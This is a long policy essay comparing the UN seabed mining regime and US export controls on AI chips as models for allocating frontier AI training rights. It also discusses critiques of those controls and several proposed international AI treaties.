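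In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that technically advanced states would take the seabed for themselves. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind, and the UN General Assembly adopted the phrase in 1970. The phrase applies to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, known in the Convention as "the Area". According to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), the Area makes up about 54% of the world's oceans.

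The legal meaning of the phrase is clearest in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), which merges the 1982 text with later changes. No state may claim any part of the Area. All rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A miner owns minerals only after recovering them under the Authority's rules. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular attention to developing countries, and the Authority must share the income fairly. A landlocked country therefore has the same standing as a coastal one, whereas the Bogotá declaration would have given orbital positions only to countries on the equator.

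### From sponsor to contract

The Convention set up what diplomats called the parallel system. On one side are states and companies with contracts. On the other are developing states and the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would run. A company gets a contract to explore for nodules as follows:

1. It finds a sponsor, which must be the member state whose nationality it has. If another member state or its citizens control the company, that state must sponsor it too.
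2. It shows that it has the money and technical ability, and that it performed well under any earlier contracts.
3. It surveys an area large enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value, and gives the Authority its data on both.
4. The Authority chooses one part within 45 days and reserves it for the Enterprise and developing states.
5. The company gets the exclusive right to explore the other part for 15 years, and priority if it later applies to mine there.

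The division works like sharing a cake when one child cuts and the other chooses. Suppose a company finds nodules worth $10 billion and divides them into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion. The Authority has the same data and can take the $6 billion part, so the company does best by dividing them evenly. The method also gives developing countries a site that the company has paid to survey. But it relies on the company's data, which the Authority can't easily check.

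### The principles behind the system

The parallel system draws on four of the five allocation principles.

| Part of the system | Principle it serves |
|---|---|
| Any member may sponsor a miner, and each has one vote in the Authority's Assembly | Equal states |
| Pioneer investors come first, then other applicants in order of arrival | Existing capability |
| Developing countries have reserved areas and special consideration when the Authority shares income | Need |
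| Applicants must prove their ability, and sponsors must supervise them | Competence |

Population has almost no role. The seabed belongs to mankind, but no formula gives each person a share. The closest the rules come is to give six of the 36 seats on the Authority's Council to developing states from six interest groups, one of which is populous countries. The competence test is narrower than an AI safety test would need to be, because it mostly concerns whether an applicant can mine. The duty to prevent harm falls largely on the sponsor and the Authority.

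The priority for pioneers was a limited form of grandfathering. A resolution adopted with the Convention covered France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four mainly Western consortia. Each could register one site if it had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining by January 1983, including at least 10% on the site it wanted. Developing countries had until January 1985 to spend the same amount. A site could cover up to 150,000 square kilometres, but the pioneer had to give up half within eight years. India, which the NPT's cut-off date had excluded from nuclear-weapon status, became the first registered pioneer in 1987.

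A pioneer that spent ten times the minimum still got only one site. Under a similar rule for AI, each established developer might get one training run, instead of the United States getting fifteen of the twenty runs because of its chips. The Convention also lets the Authority refuse an application if the sponsoring state already holds more than 2% of the unreserved seabed.

### A world limit on nickel

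The 1982 text also contained a limit similar to a training budget. Countries with mines on land feared that seabed mining would lower prices, so negotiators capped seabed nickel production for up to 25 years. The cap equalled all the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that.

If consumption had been a million tonnes a year at the start of those five years and had grown by 3% a year, the cap in the first year of mining would have been about 180,000 tonnes. The text set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, which would have left enough for three mines of the maximum permitted size, 46,500 tonnes each.

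If qualified applicants wanted more than the cap allowed, the Authority was to favour those that offered the best assurance of performance, would pay it soonest, or had invested most. Applicants that were not chosen would get priority in the next round. Reserved sites would also get priority whenever fewer reserved sites than other sites were in production.

A treaty that allowed twenty training runs a year would need a procedure like this, because more than twenty competent developers might apply. There is no record of how well the seabed procedure works, because governments dropped it before anyone had mined anything.

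### Why industrial states refused

The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan objected to the seabed rules but not to most of the treaty, which also covers shipping and fishing.

One objection was to compulsory technology transfer. A miner had to promise to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy anything equivalent on the open market. It had to make the same promise to developing states that wanted to mine the site it had given up. Members also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, so American companies would have sold technology to a competitor that their own government had helped to fund.

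Reagan also objected that others could change the rules without American consent. About 20 years after the first mine opened, three-quarters of the members could have amended the mining system for everyone, including those that voted against the change. Under the NPT, by contrast, each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment.

The United States had an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which authorised American companies to mine in international waters. According to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, Congress expected the country to join a treaty eventually. In 1984 the government licensed four consortia to explore and agreed with seven other industrial countries to avoid overlapping claims.

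By November 1993, 60 states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries. Without a new agreement, the Authority would have started work with few members that could fund it or mine the seabed.

### The 1994 Agreement

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a revised deal on 28 July 1994 to encourage universal participation. Where the Agreement conflicts with the original seabed rules, the Agreement prevails. It made these main changes:

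- The Enterprise and developing states must seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask miners and their sponsors to cooperate.
- The nickel cap and the procedure for choosing among applicants disappeared. Ordinary trade rules, including limits on subsidies, took their place.
- Members no longer have to finance the Enterprise, which must begin with joint ventures.
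- The power of three-quarters of the members to impose amendments also disappeared. The Council must now approve changes to the seabed rules by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can block them.

The Agreement also strengthened the major economies' position on the Council. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, and four to states among the largest investors. Three of the four members in either group can block most of the Council's important decisions. One consumer seat is reserved for the United States, if it wants it, because it had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. It would keep that place even if China's economy became larger.

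Developing countries kept the common heritage principle and the reserved areas. They were also promised a fund to help countries whose mines on land suffer from competition with seabed mining.

The Agreement applied provisionally from 16 November 1994 and came into force on 28 July 1996, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). Germany joined the Convention in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. By 2025 the Convention's members were 169 states and the European Union.

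The new terms were probably necessary to bring in the industrial states, but other factors helped. The Convention gives coastal states control over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and protects the passage of ships. By then, seabed mining also seemed a long way off, which made compromise easier for both sides.

The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, and President Clinton submitted both treaties for approval to the U.S. Senate, which never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators said they opposed the Convention, enough to prevent the two-thirds majority it needed. The other members had made most of the concessions Reagan wanted without getting the United States to join. They might have done better to make some of these concessions, such as the guaranteed seat, expire if the United States had not joined by a fixed date.

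### Nauru and the reserved areas

In 2008 a company registered in Nauru applied to explore part of the reserved seabed. Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, was behind this application and a similar one from Tonga. Nauru's company got its contract in 2011 and Tonga's in 2012. Another Canadian company, The Metals Company, later took control of both.

A company that wants a reserved area must be under the effective control of a developing state. The Authority treated registration in Nauru and supervision by its government as effective control, although the money and expertise came from abroad. The route attracts foreign investors because someone has already surveyed the site and the applicant does not have to give up a second one.

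Companies from rich countries can therefore use a reserve meant for poor countries at lower cost than elsewhere. Singapore and China, which both count as developing states, have also sponsored companies in reserved areas, though these companies hardly need the help.

Nauru's side of the arrangement has some merit. The country is too small to pay for a mine and the Enterprise has not mined anything, so without foreign investors the reserved areas would have stayed idle. Nauru was to receive a payment for each tonne of nodules, much as Tonga earned rent from its orbital positions. But its bargaining position is weak, because a company that dislikes one small state's terms can approach another. The Authority could help by setting a minimum payment for any state that sponsors a foreign company in a reserved area.

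Sponsorship also gave Nauru unusual influence. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider applications without them. Nauru made this request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023. According to Investing News Network, the rules were still unfinished in May 2026.

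### The same duties for rich and poor sponsors

Nauru worried that an accident might cost it far more than it could pay. It proposed asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsor owes, and the Authority's Council agreed. The tribunal's eleven seabed judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011.

A sponsoring state must make its best efforts to ensure that its company follows the rules, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). It must pass laws and actively supervise the company, because a contract with the company isn't enough. Its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's. If it has done all this, it does not have to pay for damage the company causes.

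The judges held that developing countries such as Nauru are not generally excused from supervising mining. The Convention's repeated mentions of their needs gave Nauru reason to hope for lighter duties, but the judges read these provisions as meant to help such countries take part in mining. They warn in the full opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), that if developing countries had lighter duties, companies from rich countries might look for sponsoring states "of convenience" with weaker controls. The one difference they allow is that the duty to take precautions against uncertain risks depends partly on a state's capabilities.

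The ruling's equal duties suit AI well, since a careless training run is just as dangerous when a poor country sponsors it. But countries with the same duties don't all supervise equally well. Nauru can pass a good law much more easily than it can inspect machinery several kilometres under water, and ICAO's audits found the same gap between laws and enforcement.

The ruling also leaves some victims without compensation, because nobody has to cover the remaining damage if the sponsor has done its duty and the company can't pay. The judges suggested that a trust fund could cover it. An AI regime could pay for such a fund by charging every licence holder, though no fund could cover a global catastrophe.

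### American licences since 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) before the end of the month.

American companies had to get an exploration licence before they could apply to mine until a new rule in January 2026 let them apply for the licence and for permission to mine at the same time (Marine Technology News, *NOAA Accelerates Permitting Timeline for Deep Seabed Mining Applications*, 2026). The day after NOAA announced the rule, The Metals Company submitted a combined application and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

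The application relies on work the company did under the international system. The Metals Company's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026) cites 27 research cruises in two blocks, NORI-D and TOML-F, which the company had explored under the contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Exploring areas reserved by the international system thus helped the company prepare to leave that system.

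The two sides disagree about the law. The American government treats mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Mondaq's *Race To The Seabed* adds that the American statute disclaims any sovereign or exclusive right to the seabed. But the Convention forbids its members to recognise anyone's claim to minerals obtained outside its rules. The United States is not a member, though it has long treated much of the Convention as customary law.

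As of November 2026, NOAA had not issued a commercial mining permit. In April it found the combined application fully compliant, and in May it certified, but did not approve, an exploration application for a second area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to a statement by one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

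Other companies are following. Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that one of them, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early stage of NOAA's review. The exploration leases that Tomassoni (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* are a separate matter because they cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no power.

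### What a mixed rule gains, and what an outsider can undo

A mixed rule gives negotiators more to trade than a rule with a single principle, and it lets different groups accept one treaty for different reasons. Under the seabed treaty, pioneers got secure sites, developing countries got a reserve, and every member got a vote. Negotiators could also change one part and keep the rest. In 1994, they dropped compulsory technology transfer but kept the reserved areas.

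The compromise took a long time, though. The Convention entered into force twelve years after its adoption, and the mining rules were still unfinished more than thirty years after the 1994 Agreement. The nodules stayed on the seabed in the meantime, but AI developers would go on training larger models during a similar negotiation.

A reserve would need a different form for AI. Suppose a treaty reserved ten of its twenty training runs for developing countries. Few of those countries could train a frontier model, so many would sponsor foreign developers, and the same companies would do most of the training under less experienced regulators. The Authority's later rules for other seabed minerals offer a better approach. Instead of giving up half its site, a company can offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20% in a joint venture, with half of that stake free. A stake in a training run would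 avoid dividing the run itself, and developing countries could receive income or access to the model without supervising its training.

An outsider can weaken the seabed system by attracting companies that members have sponsored, and it can keep income that the Authority would have shared. But it can't take everything; the two areas The Metals Company has applied for cover about 4% of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In AI, by contrast, one dangerous model trained outside the regime could harm everyone and defeat the purpose of the limit.

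Members also have less power over an outsider's AI model than over its minerals. A mining company needs ships, smelters and buyers, and many of these are in member states that could refuse to handle the ore. A developer can use a model on its own computers even if no one else recognises its right to do so. Members could best apply pressure by withholding chips, but the United States, which stayed outside the seabed treaty, has done more than any other government to control the supply of AI chips.

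## A quota set by one state: United States limits on AI chips

No treaty governs who may train frontier AI, but the United States has come close to deciding it alone. In January 2025, its Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set how many advanced AI chips almost every country could buy. A new administration withdrew the rule four months later, before companies had to comply. The rule remains the closest thing to a worldwide allocation of the means to develop frontier AI.

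### Three tiers of countries

The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. This covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, including those from Taiwan. How the Bureau treated a buyer then depended mainly on the country:

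- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, had no cap. Their companies generally needed no licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.
- About 150 countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, had a cap for the years 2025 to 2027. The Bureau would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them above it.
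- For 23 places, the Bureau would presume that it should refuse. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also very poor countries such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan.

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the combined speed of its chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that came to about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap, so the cap mostly did not affect universities and hospitals.

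Fifty thousand H100s training continuously could have produced Grok 4 in just under seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate for that model. But the country would have had to give every chip to one developer, and leading companies were already planning much larger clusters. The Bureau intended this result, as it wanted middle-tier countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

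The rule also required a licence to export the parameters, or weights, of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and the Bureau would normally refuse one for countries outside the top tier. The rule did not restrict published weights and added no new limits on using American models over the internet. A middle-tier country could therefore use the best models online but normally could not obtain a copy of them.

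The United States set no limit on its own chips or on the worldwide total, so the rule, like the NPT, restrained newcomers but not the leaders.

### What a flat cap means per person

India has about 1.45 billion people, so its cap allowed one chip for every 29,000 people. Luxembourg, with about 680,000 people, had the same cap, which allowed one for every 14. Nauru would have had about four chips per person, roughly 120,000 times India's allowance. The ratio was the same in the satellite plan because both schemes gave each state the same amount.

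The large allowances for small countries were mostly theoretical. Nauru has no use for 50,000 AI chips, and it could not have sold its allowance to India, as Tonga leased its orbital positions, because chips sent on to India would have counted against India's cap. The flat cap hurt only countries that wanted more chips than it allowed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the economies with the most to lose. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest country for data centres by 2026.

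### Larger quotas for trusted companies

A country could get far more than 50,000 chips if companies operating there passed a security test. The Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for these "validated" companies did not count towards the country's cap. To pass, a company had to meet a demanding American standard for protecting data and chips, control its suppliers, vet its staff, and disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in the bottom tier.

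A validated company from a middle-tier country could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 chips in each country by 2027, more than six times the ordinary national cap. But the Bureau set these quotas about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected frontier training to need. An Indian company that guarded its chips perfectly could still be barred from acquiring enough of them to catch up.

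Companies from the top tier had more freedom. They could place up to 25% of their computing power in countries outside that tier, with no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's total cap for everyone without validation. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

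The rule mixed several principles. The security test rewarded competence, but a narrower kind than a training licence would require, since a company can guard its chips well and still train a dangerous model on them. The national caps applied equally to middle-tier states, regardless of population or need.

Alliances determined most of the rest of the list, but not all of it. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, had no cap, while NATO members Poland and Portugal did. The Bureau published two conditions for the top tier. A government had to have measures that prevented others from getting the technology, and the country's companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The Bureau did not explain which condition Poland had failed.

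### Withdrawal, and new terms for China

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau also promised to formally announce the withdrawal and write a replacement. Governments that had begun to plan around a three-year cap no longer had a published figure.

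In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy on China. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips. Officials had refused licenses to export these chips to China and Macau by default, but under the rule they consider each application on its merits. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

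This last condition is an unusual quota because it rises as the buyer's rival receives more chips. Suppose American customers had received 400,000 H200s. The exporter could then apply to send up to 200,000 to China, four times the number of similar chips that the withdrawn rule would have allowed India over three years. Approval was not guaranteed, but China, which was in the bottom tier in January 2025, could now hope for more chips than its middle-tier neighbours had been offered.

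The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access again on 16 November, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The new steps covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. This closes a gap, since a developer can train a model on rented chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own.

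### Three days of Fable 5

The 2025 rule had left everyone free to use American models over the internet. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, as Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

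The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

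Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and disagreed that this justified recalling the model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government had also been in dispute with the company over military uses of its models. The government had not published its reasons, so customers abroad could not judge how serious the danger was.

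The government later reversed the order. But a German engineer had lost access on the same day as a Chinese one, so a country's place in the top tier had offered no protection. The order also weakened the argument that states can be excluded from frontier development because they can use other countries' models instead.

### Two published critiques

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* argues that American control over AI chips and models raises three problems of global justice, drawn respectively from Aaron James's theory of fair trade, Laura Valentini's account of coercion, and Charles Beitz's view that economic interdependence creates duties of justice.

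In discussing fair trade, the essay compares chip controls with strict patent rules, which may suit rich countries but deny poorer ones a fair gain. The comparison fits Malaysia well, which had customers and building plans that a cap would have limited. It is weaker for a country such as Chad, which would not have come near its cap and whose main obstacles are a lack of money and electricity.

The argument from coercion would be weaker if the United States had only refused to sell its own goods, since that doesn't usually coerce the would-be buyer. But it also claimed the right to stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to an Indian company when both were willing, because the factory used American tools. A foreign company that ignored this could lose access to American suppliers and customers. By Valentini's definition, this constrains the Indian company's freedom, and the United States owes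 it a justification.

The third argument is that AI infrastructure is an essential input to the world economy, like energy or water. The Cairo Review acknowledges that people made this infrastructure, but this argument from interdependence doesn't depend on common ownership. It supports a right to a fair share of AI use more directly than a right to train AI.

The essay is also wrong that the 2025 rule stopped companies from making models such as GPT-4 available to users in certain countries. GPT-4 was below the rule's threshold, and the rule restricted only the transfer of weights. The essay's warning that whoever controls online access can shut it off applies much better to the June 2026 order.

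The other critique, Shivam Kumar's *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), appeared four days before that order. Kumar, a law student in India, objects mainly to how the United States made its decisions. It sorted every country into a tier without consulting them, and a country that disagreed had no right to an explanation and no court or panel to appeal to. WTO rules restrict some export bans but contain a broad exception for national security, and no WTO panel has applied these rules to AI chips. Kumar adds that the US rules keep changing for domestic reasons. Within a week of the January 2026 rule, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of newer chips to China for two years.

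Orders too large for the small-order exemption needed a licence even when a middle-tier country was below its cap, not only after it reached the cap, as Kumar writes. The Bureau of Industry and Security would refuse licences above the cap. The Bureau also gave general reasons at length and invited comments. But the Bureau (2025) recorded only 67 comments by the deadline, on a rule that affected nearly every country, and Kumar is right that foreign governments could not use the process to challenge the tiers themselves.

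Kumar concedes that even a fairer system, with published criteria, a right of review and shared obligations, would let some states have more chips than others, and that technically advanced states would have the most influence over the criteria. Kumar still thinks wider participation is worthwhile, and gives the example of CoCom, a Cold War group of Western states that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had more members and published control lists, replaced it in 1996.

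If every workable rule for an AI treaty sorts countries into tiers, a state cannot show that a rule is unjust merely by pointing to its own place in a lower tier.

### The security reply

The first argument for the controls is that a mistake would be hard to undo. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model for good and can send it anywhere. The Bureau feared that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, and that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access. Chips are easier to track than weights, but Chinese companies had already bought restricted ones through foreign subsidiaries. Controls on exports to China alone would not cover those sales, so the Bureau had to look at exports everywhere.

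A flat cap also makes more sense as a security measure than as a way to share out a benefit. A cluster's training capacity depends on its total size, so a cluster of 100,000 chips is as powerful in Luxembourg as in India. To match Luxembourg's allowance per person, India would have needed about 107 million chips, more than six times the world's total.

Asking for consent first could have made any control impossible. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and as Kumar notes, Russia has in effect blocked new controls on advanced chips there since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A rule that needed the approval of every country it restricted would let the governments it was meant to stop veto it. The United States, which would be blamed if its chips helped an enemy build a weapon, is also entitled to refuse to supply them.

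The rule was also milder than its critics suggest. It still allowed small orders, published models and online access, and any company outside the bottom tier could get the larger quotas if it passed the test. The Bureau hoped a delay of about a year would give developers time to find the dangers of each new generation of models before it spread. People in poor countries would benefit too, since they are no safer than anyone else from an engineered disease.

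This is a strong argument for limiting large clusters and protecting weights, but it doesn't justify everything in the rule. Part of the Bureau's reasoning was that American security requires American leadership in AI, and the 2026 rule is meant to keep China's computing capability below that of the United States. Someone in Warsaw or Nairobi has reason to want dangerous models kept from terrorists, but not necessarily to want American companies to stay ahead. Defenders can answer that a comfortable lead lets the leaders take more care. That depends on whether they use the extra time for safety work, which the rule did not require American developers to do.

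The effectiveness of the controls is also uncertain. The Cairo Review points out that Nvidia designed a weaker chip to comply with earlier limits, and that controls encourage China to develop its own chips. CSIS warns that the caps could push middle-tier countries towards freely available Chinese models. But Bessent, who was defending his own government's policy, thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. The smuggling of chips into China suggests that the Bureau was right to worry about diversion but had not stopped it.

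### Unfair shares and an unfair procedure

Some complaints about these rules concern how many chips each country gets, and others concern who decides. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. If every state had voted on the 2025 caps and a majority had approved the same figures, India could still object that it got one chip for every 29,000 people, but not that Washington had decided alone. If the United States had set the caps by itself but based them on population, India would have no complaint about its share, but a foreign government could still change that share at any time.

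| Complaint | Shares or procedure? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| India had the same cap as Luxembourg | Shares | A cap that took account of population or planned use |
| Trusted middle-tier companies had to stay a year behind | Shares | Larger quotas for those that pass a stricter test |
| Poland had a cap and Ireland did not | Both | A published test, with reasons for each result |
| The United States set every tier | Procedure | Votes for the other states |
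| Nobody could appeal | Procedure | An independent panel |
| Foreigners lost two models without an explanation | Both | Guaranteed access, and reasons for any suspension |

The Cairo Review's arguments from trade and interdependence are about how much each country gets, while its argument from coercion and most of Kumar's essay are about how that is decided. The security reply answers the first kind better. It can explain why large clusters should be rare and why a small country's cap might equal a large one's. On procedure, it can explain why China should not have a veto over exports to China, but it gives no reason to deny Germany or India a vote or to deny Poland an explanation.

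Germany had the best share on offer, with no cap, but it had no more say in the quota than Nauru. When the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, Germany had no more right to object than a country in the bottom tier.

The procedure also got worse over time. The Bureau took comments on the 2025 rule and published a long defence of it. It issued the 2026 rule on China as final without inviting comments, as American law permits for export controls. The order to Anthropic came without published reasons.

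Secrecy can be justified, because publishing a way to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. A government could still show the evidence in confidence to a small panel that included experts from other countries. Within days, and without publishing the method, the panel could confirm the danger or recommend that the government restore access. The United States would lose some freedom to act and would have to trust the panel with its secrets. But governments that rely on American models would have some assurance that the next suspension had a reason.

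## Proposals for AI treaties: who may train and what the others receive

The countries in the middle tier of the American chip rule had no chance to bargain over it, but they could refuse to join a treaty until its terms were acceptable. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several treaties and joint projects for frontier AI. Most of these proposals would leave frontier training to states that already have chips, money or engineers, and offer other states a share of the benefits.

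An early example is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in October 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Only the consortium would develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. Hausenloy and his co-authors left aside whether governments would agree.

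Five later proposals go into more detail. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes an alliance that would regulate AI and control the supply of chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines a chip agreement with a joint project led by the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft ban written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The blueprint for middle-sized economies, by a different Abecassis and colleagues, also appeared in November 2025. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, models a joint project on the satellite organisation Intelsat.

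| Proposal | Who may train frontier models | Principle | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | The consortium | Membership | A share of the benefits, for members |
| O'Keefe | Developers in states that enforce common safety rules | Safety competence | Cheap access, computing capacity, training or cash |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Developers in certified states, then one allied project | Safety competence, then existing capability | Chips, and permission to train smaller models |
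| Scher and colleagues | Nobody | The same ceiling for all | Current AI, security, computing for permitted uses |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A new joint developer, alongside the existing ones | Pooled capability | Guaranteed access, for members |
| Forethought | One project, and any developer it approves | Contribution | A tenth of the shares, cheap access, promises of non-aggression |

None of these proposals allocates training rights by population or need. Any that use those principles apply them to the benefits. O'Keefe's safety rule is formally open to most states, but the four leading developers he names are all American.

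### One ceiling for everyone

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the draft allows, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. The draft would therefore allow no frontier training anywhere, possibly for decades.

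The ban would work only if almost every country joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other states with security guarantees and computing power for permitted uses, and pressuring reluctant ones with sanctions.

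All states would be subject to the same ceiling, but they would not have an equal say in governing the treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. Most governments would have no seat when the council discussed the most important change, which would be to raise the ceiling or end the ban.

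An equal ceiling also preserves unequal starting positions. The draft lets people go on using current AI, so a company that had trained a model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty could presumably keep selling it if inspectors thought it safe. A newcomer could use at most a five-hundredth of that compute to train a model. Newcomers can usually close such a gap with better algorithms, but the draft restricts that research too, because better algorithms would make small training runs dangerous. The United States would also keep most of the world's chips, so it could run more copies of the permitted models than anyone else.

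Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but its companies would keep much of the advantage they had when the ban began.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. These views are compatible, since a country can gain from restraint and still hold out for better terms.

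Negotiators could reduce the inequality in several ways, each with a drawback. They could let countries that are behind train up to the level of the best existing model, as the ozone treaty let developing countries use CFCs for longer, but that would mean more of the training the ban is meant to prevent. They could withdraw all models above the ceiling, but millions of people use them. They could also require the owners to give every member access, but the other members would then depend on the owners to keep their promise.

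### Chips in exchange for regulation

O'Keefe's proposed alliance depends on the supply of chips. By his count, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Alliance members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems from non-members. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

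The benefits compensate for the cost of regulation. States that expect to gain most from AI would have to contribute. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead the drafting of the terms, partly because many developing countries were disappointed by the IAEA's help with nuclear technology. China may also offer developing countries technology with fewer conditions.

Belfield makes the exchange more explicit. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, much as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Frontier training would later move into a project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. The project would begin with a small pilot, grow in stages, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with rival states.

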